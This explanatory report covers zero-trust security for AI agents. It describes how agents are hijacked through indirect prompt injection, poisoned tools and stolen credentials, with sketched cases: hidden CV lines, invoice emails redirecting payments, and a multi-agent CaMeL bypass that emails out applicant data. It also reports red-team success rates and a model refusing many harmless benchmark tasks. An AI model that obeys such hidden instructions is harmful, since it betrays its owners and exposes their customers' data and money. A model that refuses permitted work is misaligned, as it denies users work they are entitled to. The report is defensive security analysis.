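# Zero-trust security for AI agents that can be hijacked

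## How AI agents are hijacked and what zero trust means

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants no access by default, checks each request and assumes that a breach has already happened. It began with office networks, but security agencies, standards bodies and software vendors now apply it to AI agents. These are language models connected to software that lets them call tools and act over several steps. An agent may read a stranger's email and then use its owner's credentials to move money or delete files. Anyone who can influence what the agent reads, which tools it uses or which keys it holds may therefore be able to act through it. A hijacked agent carries out an attacker's aims while using its own valid identity and access.

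### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published jointly by the US standards institute NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems may contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them. According to ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, people set an agent's goals, constraints and permissions, and the agent then works towards the goals over time, changing course as results come in, whereas a chatbot only gives advice.

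An imaginary agent handles a company's supplier invoices. An employee types an instruction to pay this week's bills. The scaffolding puts that instruction into a block of text, along with descriptions of the tools for searching the mailbox, opening attachments and making payments. The model reads the block and produces a request to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search, using a key that the company issued to the agent, and adds the emails it finds to the same block. The model reads the whole block again and requests an attachment, then requests a payment in a later round. The loop runs until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request.

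The model only outputs requests for actions, and ordinary software carries them out, so a defender can check each request before it runs. The agent is vulnerable because everything it reads, whoever wrote it, goes into the same block of text as its owner's instruction.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data. SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending their own command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from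 all the preceding text, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. In David C's example, recruitment software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it for interview.

Developers can partly reduce the risk by training models to give priority to the owner's instructions, marking outside text as data, and filtering out suspicious content. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and warns that attackers can endlessly reword an attack to get past a list of banned phrases. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way the database attack can be. This argument is based on how models work, and doesn't establish how rare successful attacks could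 become. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports a similar conclusion about AI security in general. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and NIST presents it as a reason to monitor and update systems continuously.

### Three routes to compromise

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email or web page. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, only to something it will read. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on shared supercomputers, lists less obvious hiding places, including the header of an astronomical image file and a temporary folder shared by several users' jobs.

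A *poisoned tool* is a tool whose code or description someone has written or altered to misdirect the agent that uses it. Agents can get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, so they have the same supply-chain problem as other software. A tool's description and output both go into the text the model reads, so either can carry hidden instructions, just as an email can. Li and colleagues point out that because the agent called the tool on purpose, what happens next looks like normal operation.

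An attacker with *stolen credentials* doesn't need to trick the model. Agents reach other systems with passwords, API keys (strings that a program presents to an online service) and tokens. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on identity for agents, describes keys and tokens left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and a growing risk of leaks as agents carry them across networks and tools. It also describes a habit of giving agents a person's login, which may leave the service unable to tell the person from the agent.

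Prompt injection and poisoned tools make the genuine agent work for the attacker. A thief with a stolen key instead impersonates the agent, perhaps from another computer. Defenders may catch the thief because the request comes from an unfamiliar machine or because the sender can't prove possession of a matching cryptographic secret. These checks don't expose a hijacked agent, since it runs on the right machine with the right key. Attackers can also combine the two routes, for instance by getting a hijacked agent to send out its own credentials.

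An agent can also do harm without an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. Tight permissions help against both hijacking and control incidents. *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with broad access may delete whole datasets while pursuing a legitimate goal. The official terminology is still developing. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December.

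### Where zero trust came from

Organisations traditionally defended their networks at the edge. A firewall kept strangers out, and people who logged in got broad access to the systems inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes how this failed. Once attackers got past the edge, they could move freely from one internal system to the next, which is called lateral movement. Remote work, cloud services and employees' own devices also made it hard to say where the edge was. The US Defense Department had already worked on a design, "black core", that secured individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised the case against trusting a device because of its place on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust".

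Rose and colleagues compare the older model to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to the thing it protects, which shrinks the area of assumed trust beyond it. The formal definition requires accurate decisions on each request, with the least privilege needed, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its current task needs.

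The document sets out seven tenets, which its authors call an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, and a place on the company's own network earns no trust.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session and carries the least privilege that the task needs. Permission for one resource does not open another.
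4. The decision depends on changing circumstances as well as fixed rules: who is asking, with which software, on a device in what condition, at what time, and whether the behaviour fits earlier patterns.
5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software, and may refuse connections from any that have known flaws.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access, and can recur while the work goes on.
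7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its rules.

The third tenet is looser than the definition, because it grants access for each session instead of each request. Rose and colleagues also allow that the check may have happened only "sometime recently". This seldom matters much for a person at a desk, but an agent can open a session with nothing suspicious on its record, read a malicious email a few seconds later, and go on making requests in the same session. The sixth tenet provides for a fresh check, but only when something looks abnormal.

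### One request, step by step

Two components check requests. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues trace an employee's request to reach a human resources database from a company laptop.

A small program on the laptop forwards the request to the decision point, which consists of a policy administrator and a policy engine. The administrator passes the request to the engine, which checks it against the organisation's access rules and other information, such as the employee's role, whether the laptop has its latest security updates, recent reports of attacks and activity logs. The engine then grants or denies access and records the decision. If it grants access, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, and may supply a key for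 that session. The laptop program and the gateway together form the enforcement point. Encrypted data flows between them until the work ends, the session times out or the employee fails a renewed identity check, and the connection then closes.

An invoice agent's request to the payment system goes through the same process as the employee's request to the database. In this case, the agent has read an email with a hidden instruction to pay a new account, and it requests the payment. Its identity is genuine, its token is valid, its machine is up to date, and the rules allow it to make payments, which is what the company deployed it for. Every component works as designed, so the policy engine approves the request, the gateway opens, and the money goes to the attacker.

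### The confused deputy

Li and colleagues use the term "hijacked authorized agent" for a hijacked agent that acts within its valid permissions. Authentication blocks impostors and authorization stops programs from exceeding their permissions, but a hijacked agent doesn't need to impersonate anyone or exceed its permissions. On the supercomputers they studied, an agent inherits the access of the user who launched it. If that user works on three projects, the agent can read data from all three and send it out through the encrypted connection to its own language model, which the site has already approved. They judge that checking who is making a request, and in what context, is necessary but not sufficient.

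That is a fair description of how organisations usually deploy zero trust, but it is slightly unfair to the 2020 text. Rose and colleagues included behaviour among the factors a policy engine may use, and expected an engine that analyses patterns of access to detect an account behaving unusually. The main disagreement is over how often a hijacked agent behaves unusually. Li and colleagues expect its pattern of work to look much as it did before, which is plausible for an invoice agent that makes one more payment. A sudden download of the whole customer database would be easier to detect.

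The underlying problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there, which translated users' code, also kept usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output replaced the billing records. A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

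Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its operators and its user, and no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He favoured a fix called a "capability", a single object that combines a file's name with permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

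David C argues that this cure will only partly work for agents, because programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler wrote statistics for one purpose and debugging output for another, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model uses both an instruction and an email it has read to make the same prediction, so a programmer has no comparable place to attach separate authority.

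Governments have also taken up the idea. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced the release of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. TechInformed reports that the guidance describes a confused-deputy scenario, in which a person with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what that person could not do directly. The action runs under the agent's identity, which makes the misuse harder for the gateway to detect and, because the audit logs may look legitimate, harder for investigators too.

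Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020, two years before anyone coined the term "prompt injection". In a short passage on software agents that help run a network, they warned that an attacker might trick such an agent into performing a task the attacker had no privilege to perform, or might obtain the agent's credentials and impersonate it.

### Preventing a hijack and limiting its damage

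Defenders can try to prevent a hijack by training models to resist hidden instructions, filtering what the models read and vetting their tools. They can also limit what a hijacked agent is able to do by applying least privilege, segmenting systems so that a compromised part can reach few others, issuing credentials that cover only a narrow task, and requiring human approval for risky actions.

Zero trust mainly limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. None of its seven tenets calls for inspecting an email for hidden instructions, though a device check or a renewed login can stop an impersonator who uses stolen credentials. Rose and colleagues claim that a well-built system should keep a compromised account from reaching resources it doesn't normally use, but they concede that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database.

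Some researchers extend the approach to systems in which several language models work together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey such systems in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*. In these systems, one model's corrupted output becomes the next one's input, a kind of lateral movement through text. The researchers want every input and output treated as potentially malicious and verified before anything acts on it. Software can do that for a payment request with an amount and an account number, but verifying a paragraph of free text still runs into the difficulty David C describes.

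Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent pay only suppliers already on file, at bank details the agent cannot change. A hidden instruction can hijack the agent just as easily as before, but it cannot make the agent pay the attacker's account. The agent can still pay a genuine bill twice. David C recommends planning for the remaining risk by assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and suggests that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may be a poor use of a language model. Some of the risk is unavoidable because the agent needs access to do its work. Li and colleagues note that even a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software, has to leave an agent the files, tools and network connections its task requires.

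An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. It can fall because the model ignored the hidden instruction, or because the model followed it and a gateway blocked the payment it tried to make. In the second case, the agent is as easy to hijack as before, and the losses can return as soon as someone widens its permissions.

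## What NIST, OWASP and vendors recommend

NIST, the software-security foundation OWASP and the companies that sell agents make largely overlapping recommendations for securing them. Most of the published advice is to give each agent its own identity, issue it narrow credentials that expire quickly, check each action, isolate the agent from systems it doesn't need, keep logs, and ask a person before anything risky. These ideas come mostly from the established field of identity and access management, which governs who may use what. The hard part is applying them to a program that chooses its own next step.

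### NIST's unfinished programme

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published in February, proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper consists largely of questions, including how zero trust should apply to agent authorization, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and which controls could limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The project covers agents inside enterprises and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses.

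NIST drew on those comments for its August article, which lists the bad habits it sees in early deployments: shared logins, long-lived keys, overly broad access and too much reliance on human approval. In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed with principles for building something better. NIST also plans "control overlays", which would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, but its project page listed none for agents when NIST updated it on 20 October. (Recent NIST pages use "super intelligence" for AI because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains, an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to adopt the term.)

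The most concrete finished document is IR 8587, on protecting tokens, which NIST (2026) released in final form on 15 September. NIST has not yet released its promised practice guide, which will include example systems built in its own laboratories.

### A separate identity for every agent

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it, instead of using an employee's login. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also treats agents as identities in their own right. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the consultancy Infosys, adds that identity systems designed for human users don't account for one agent acting for several people within a single task and passing work to subagents.

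An agent could prove who it is with a password, but then someone has to store the password where the agent can find it, and a thief may find it there too. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids this. It is a standard for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, meaning running programs, and Booth and colleagues list it, with its companion software SPIRE, as one way to identify agents. For a company's support agent, it would work like this:

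1. An administrator registers a rule with the SPIRE server: a program built from a certain software image and running under a certain account gets the name "support-agent".
2. A SPIRE helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The support agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity. It presents no password.
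4. The helper checks with the operating system and the hosting platform which program is calling, and compares the result with the rule.
5. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a short-lived certificate with its name on it. The helper replaces the certificate before it expires.

Other services can now tell the support agent from a person or another program. But the certificate doesn't depend on what the agent has read, so a hijacked agent still gets it renewed on schedule.

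Consumer agents are a harder case because a shop has no control over the identity of a customer's agent, which may use the customer's password. NIST reports that standards bodies are in the early stages of developing agent credentials bound to a user's identity.

### Short-lived, scoped credentials

After a service identifies an agent, it must still determine what the agent may do on a user's behalf. MCP relies on the OAuth standard for this. The user signs in to an authorization server and approves a limited set of permissions, such as reading support tickets. The server then gives the agent a token for those permissions, so the agent never sees the user's password.

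An OAuth extension called token exchange can narrow the grant further. The agent sends the server the user's token and proof of its own identity, and requests a new token for one service. The server returns a token that names both the user and the agent acting for them, with fewer permissions, a single intended recipient (the "audience") and an early expiry. The standard leaves the narrowing to the server's policy, so a carelessly configured server can return a token with just as much access as before.

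Ordinary OAuth permissions are also coarse, since permission to "read tickets" usually covers all tickets. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program request much more specific permissions, and to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that aims to reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* treats such chains of delegation as a separate use case.

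Anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, even if its permissions are narrow. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties a token to its holder with a pair of cryptographic keys. When the agent asks for a token, it sends the public key in a short message signed with the private key, which it keeps. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every later request, the agent sends a newly signed message containing the request type, the destination address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service verifies the signature, checks that the key matches the token, and rejects stale messages.

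A thief who finds a DPoP-bound token in a log file can't use it without the private key needed to produce the signature. DPoP gives no protection if the thief also takes the key, or if an attacker has hijacked the agent itself.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) published a draft of NIST IR 8587, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, the final version limits the lifetime of access and identity tokens to one hour, requires every token to name its audience, and forbids writing tokens to logs. Under the final version, high-impact systems should replace their token-signing keys at least every 90 days, and other systems within a year.

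Anyone who holds one of those signing keys can forge tokens. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) describes an attack, cited in the guidance, in which foreign actors used a single stolen key to get into government email and took more than 60,000 messages from one agency.

Mascellino notes that IR 8587 is voluntary and covers the signed tokens that agents use, but not the wider risks of agent access, for which NIST and CISA are still writing guidelines. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* that IR 8587 is mainly about tokens signed with public-key cryptography. The static API keys that concern NIST in its August article carry no such signature, so they are mostly outside the scope of IR 8587.

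### A worked example: one support ticket

In a hypothetical example, a company has 40,000 customer records and an AI support agent that answers tickets and can read 12 records a second. A customer forwards a suspicious email to the support desk. The email contains a hidden instruction to collect customer records and send them to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

| What the agent holds | Records it can reach |
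|---|---|
| Standing access to all records | 40,000, in about 56 minutes |
| A one-hour token for all records | 40,000 |
| A five-minute token for all records | 3,600 |
| A five-minute token for this ticket's customer | 1 |

The one-hour limit on token lifetime in IR 8587 doesn't help against a hijacked agent, which can do a great deal in an hour. The limit makes more sense against a thief who finds an old token. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes helps, but most of the protection comes from restricting what the token allows the agent to do.

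The last row also depends on who chooses the customer. If the agent can get a token for any ticket it names, a hidden instruction can make it request tokens for every ticket in turn. The ticketing system therefore has to identify the open ticket to the authorization server, which has to refuse token requests for any other ticket.

One record can still leak. The agent has to read the record to answer the customer and send messages to do its job, so the attacker can make it copy the record into an email, a web search or a link. The company could close one of these channels by allowing replies only to the address on file, but every other channel the agent may legitimately use needs its own rule. An attacker can also send the same email to a thousand customers. If they all forward it to the support desk, each ticket puts one record at risk, for a total of a thousand.

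### Authorization of each action

OWASP's advice on language-model applications is to have the systems that receive an agent's requests decide whether to allow them, and never to leave that decision to the model. This applies the policy decision point from the 2020 zero-trust architecture to tool calls. NIST points to AuthZEN, a specification that gives software a common way to consult an external decision point.

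A series of individually approved requests can produce a result that nobody approved. One reader commented under NIST's article that an agent may switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path to the same goal while each authorization remains valid. Booth and colleagues raise the related problem that a user who is allowed to see each of several sources may not be allowed to see what an agent can infer by combining them.

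They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so policies can take the origin into account. This seems their most promising defense against a confused deputy. For example, the payment system could apply stricter rules once an invoice agent has opened an email from outside. But the agent opens outside emails all day, so rules strict enough to stop every attack might also stop most of its work.

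### Segmentation, sandboxing and logging

Many developers run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so the agents can reach everything the developers can. NIST recommends putting local agents inside hardened scaffolding or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. Segmentation similarly limits what an agent can reach over the network. The support agent's container might connect to the ticket database and the mail gateway but have no route to payroll.

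These barriers also limit the harm from mistakes in the permissions. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. A payroll password is of little use to an agent that has no connection to the payroll system.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent so that nobody can alter the logs undetected, and how to trace each action back to a human authorization. *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* (Kotz) summarises comments from two industry coalitions that want durable logs separating what a person intended from what the agent did, which investigators would need to know after a hijack. The joint US incident guidance, described in Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, as ten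 voluntary practices, also covers preparing for and detecting incidents. Logs can't prevent the first leak, though, and in the support-ticket example the record may have leaked before anyone checks the logs.

### Human approval and consent fatigue

OWASP recommends asking a person to approve high-impact actions. NIST accepts that many people see human approval as fundamental, but warns about consent fatigue, where people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Attackers already exploit this with ordinary logins by sending someone repeated sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can create the same habit in its user even without an attacker.

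Agents can also misuse elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a user supply more information partway through a task. NIST points out that an agent could use it to request a password and then impersonate the user, and that the MCP specification includes a warning against using it for sensitive information.

One remedy is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves together. If the user approves it before the agent opens any outside material, instructions hidden in that material can't shape the plan, but it has to be specific enough to exclude what an attacker would want. Narrow permissions also reduce the need for approvals. If the support agent can reply only to the address on file, nobody has to approve each recipient.

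### OWASP's lists and "least agency"

OWASP published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list covers:

1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker redirects what the agent is working towards, for example through indirect prompt injection.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: an attacker exploits access that the agent has inherited or borrowed.
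4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: poisoned tools and other compromised components from outside.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent runs code that serves an attacker.
6. Memory and context poisoning: an attacker corrupts information that the agent stores for later.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: one fault spreads through connected systems.
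9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a person approves something harmful because they trust the agent.
10. Rogue agents: agents depart from their intended purpose.

OWASP also promotes a principle of "least agency", giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. Under this principle, the company would consider whether the support agent should send replies or only draft them for an employee, before using least privilege to restrict it to one customer's record.

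The idea builds on "Excessive Agency", which ranked sixth in the 2025 edition of OWASP's older list for language-model applications. OWASP divides it into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email tricks the assistant into forwarding private information. The developer could have used a tool that only reads mail, requested read-only access from the mail service, or required the user to press "send". Any of these would have blocked the attack, and the user would have lost nothing from the first two, since the assistant only had to summarise.

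### The vendors' frameworks

Anthropic's May 2026 guide to zero trust for agents sorts its controls into three tiers. The tiers are useful because a company trying out a read-only assistant needs fewer controls than a bank whose agent moves money. Microsoft's *Zero Trust for AI* extends the company's existing principles to AI systems: verify explicitly, use least privilege and assume breach.

Both companies sell agents, so they have a commercial interest in persuading customers that the right controls make agents safe enough to deploy. They also have more experience of running agents than most of their critics. The Anthropic guide cites no sources, which is common in practical guides but makes it harder for outsiders to weigh that interest against that experience. A security team cannot tell which of its recommendations come from tests, which from incidents and which from the judgement of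 Anthropic's staff.

### How much weight expert agreement can bear

OWASP presents its lists as a way to raise awareness and puts testable requirements in separate verification standards. The lists name risks and suggest mitigations, but critics object that they don't set testable requirements themselves. An auditor can check a one-hour token limit in a server's settings, but there is no comparable check for least agency. The objection applies better to companies that treat a Top 10 as a certificate.

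Another reader makes a more basic criticism in a comment under NIST's article, that permissions control what an agent can reach but "not what the agent does with the permission". The support-ticket example supports this. NIST doesn't claim otherwise. It offers the article as a reminder that established identity practices are the place to start, and it expects the standards to evolve.

Agreement among NIST, OWASP and vendors is good evidence that experienced practitioners consider these controls sensible. Their advice on stolen credentials can also draw on decades of incidents with ordinary software. But the guidance doesn't measure how often a control stops a hijacked agent or how much damage it prevents, and the agreement doesn't show that anyone has tested the controls.

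These recommendations are also less independent than their number suggests. Mascellino reports that nearly 250 public comments shaped IR 8587, and that Google, Microsoft, Okta and Amazon Web Services were among the companies that contributed through a CISA partnership. NIST based its August article partly on comments from the same industry, so when Microsoft and NIST recommend the same thing, they may be drawing on the same people. Some contributors are cautious about how much of the advice organisations can follow today. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used login standards, told NIST that agents need detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

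## What controlled tests show

A model's resistance to hidden instructions reduces the number of successful attacks, but it is not a security boundary, because it varies with the wording of an attack and an attacker can keep changing the wording. A payment gateway's list of approved accounts stays the same however the attack is worded.

### Attacks that adapt to the model

Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark developed at ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a bank account and a travel-booking service. The standard version has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, which combine into 949 test cases. In each case, the agent comes across text with a hidden instruction while working on a user's task. The benchmark records whether the agent finishes the task and whether it does what the attacker wants.

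*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes an early US government test that used AgentDojo. The agent tested ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks, then tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Both figures are for the same model, so the rise came from the attack alone. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, though they weren't designed for them.

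CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Newer models resist hijacking much better, but not completely. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. *Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the success rates for individual models at 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is a problem if an attacker can easily make many attempts. An attacker who sends 200 emails, each with an independent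 0.5% chance of working, has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

The most recent figures are lower still for some models, but they come from an easier test. In October, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of attacks in a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together. With no added defence, the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5, and they succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark and doesn't show that the model can withstand attacks designed for it.

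### Permissions for one task

If the model can fail, a company needs to limit what the agent can do before an attack arrives. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a way to apply least privilege to each task instead of each job role. The agent receives a permission only if three checks allow it:

1. A role ceiling lists every permission that a department's agents may ever hold.
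2. A classifier, a small language model trained for this one job, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. A set of prohibitions removes dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy lets that department combine them.

Noyan used 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the fewest permissions it needed, out of 15. The classifier trained on 500 tasks, and the main results come from the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31. Role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this exposure, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. The prohibitions removed no further exposure, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination.

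The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% suggests that basing an agent's permissions on job roles makes them far too broad. But the score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that removed all permissions would score 100% even though it couldn't complete any work.

With the classifier alone, 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a deployment limit of less than 10%. No version tested met that limit while also keeping unnecessary permissions low enough. Noyan blames much of the remaining error on coarse permissions. "Read database", for example, covers both harmless and sensitive records, and accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants.

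The evaluation included no live attack. Every task was legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if an attacker had tampered with the task description. An instruction in an email that the agent opens later can't expand its permissions, because the system has already fixed them. A support agent is more exposed, since its task description may be a ticket that a stranger wrote. If an attacker gets past the classifier, the prohibitions add little protection. They cut the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and left the other three unchanged. In the three departments with lower ceilings, they also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks.

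A company can also keep credentials away from the model. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the agent and its tools in separate containers and gives each secret only to the container that needs it. A hijacked agent then has no key to leak, although it can still ask the tool to use the key. The evaluation compares the platform's features with those of four rivals but does not test it against attack.

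### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent read hostile text but stops the text from choosing the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends Bob a message about a meeting. CaMeL would handle it like this:

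1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but nothing from outside, and writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the channel's contents in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the contents and returns an address.
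4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against security policies, and allows or blocks the call.

If an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to send out the company's files, it can't add a step, because the privileged model has already written the program. It might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which is why CaMeL also needs the last check.

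The design applies Hardy's idea of capabilities. It attaches authority in the interpreter, outside the model, which partly addresses David C's doubts about capabilities as a solution.

This protection can also block ordinary work. A policy that allows messages only to addresses from trusted sources would block the message to Bob even without an attacker, because Bob's real address also comes from the channel.

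### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialist agents. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL. The team left the policies in step 5 off, so the results cover only the separation of planning from reading.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
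|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The completion figures are for tasks without attacks, and those for Fable 5 leave out the many harmless tasks it refused. Most of the drop in completion came from having to plan in advance. An ordinary agent can change course after reading a file, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. The drop was generally smaller for stronger models, presumably because they write better programs.

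For GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced completed work by 13 percentage points and prevented no attacks in this test. The case for still using it is that its protection doesn't depend on an attack's wording, so it should also stop new hidden instructions from adding steps to the plan, a benefit that a fixed set of attacks can't measure.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks with the policies on. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that it finished 7 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using the fairly small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49, including 6 of the 21 in Slack. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it runs. In 17 tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT rejected the agent's plan as unsafe although nobody was attacking.

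### What CaMeL's guarantee excludes

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add new actions to a single agent's plan, but this guarantee can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database text as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. The third agent took the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the data out.

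The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and outside data between agents separately. No attack in the benchmark succeeded, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0%. The researchers also concede that the interpreter can fail to track some indirect dependencies between values, a flaw multi-CaMeL inherits.

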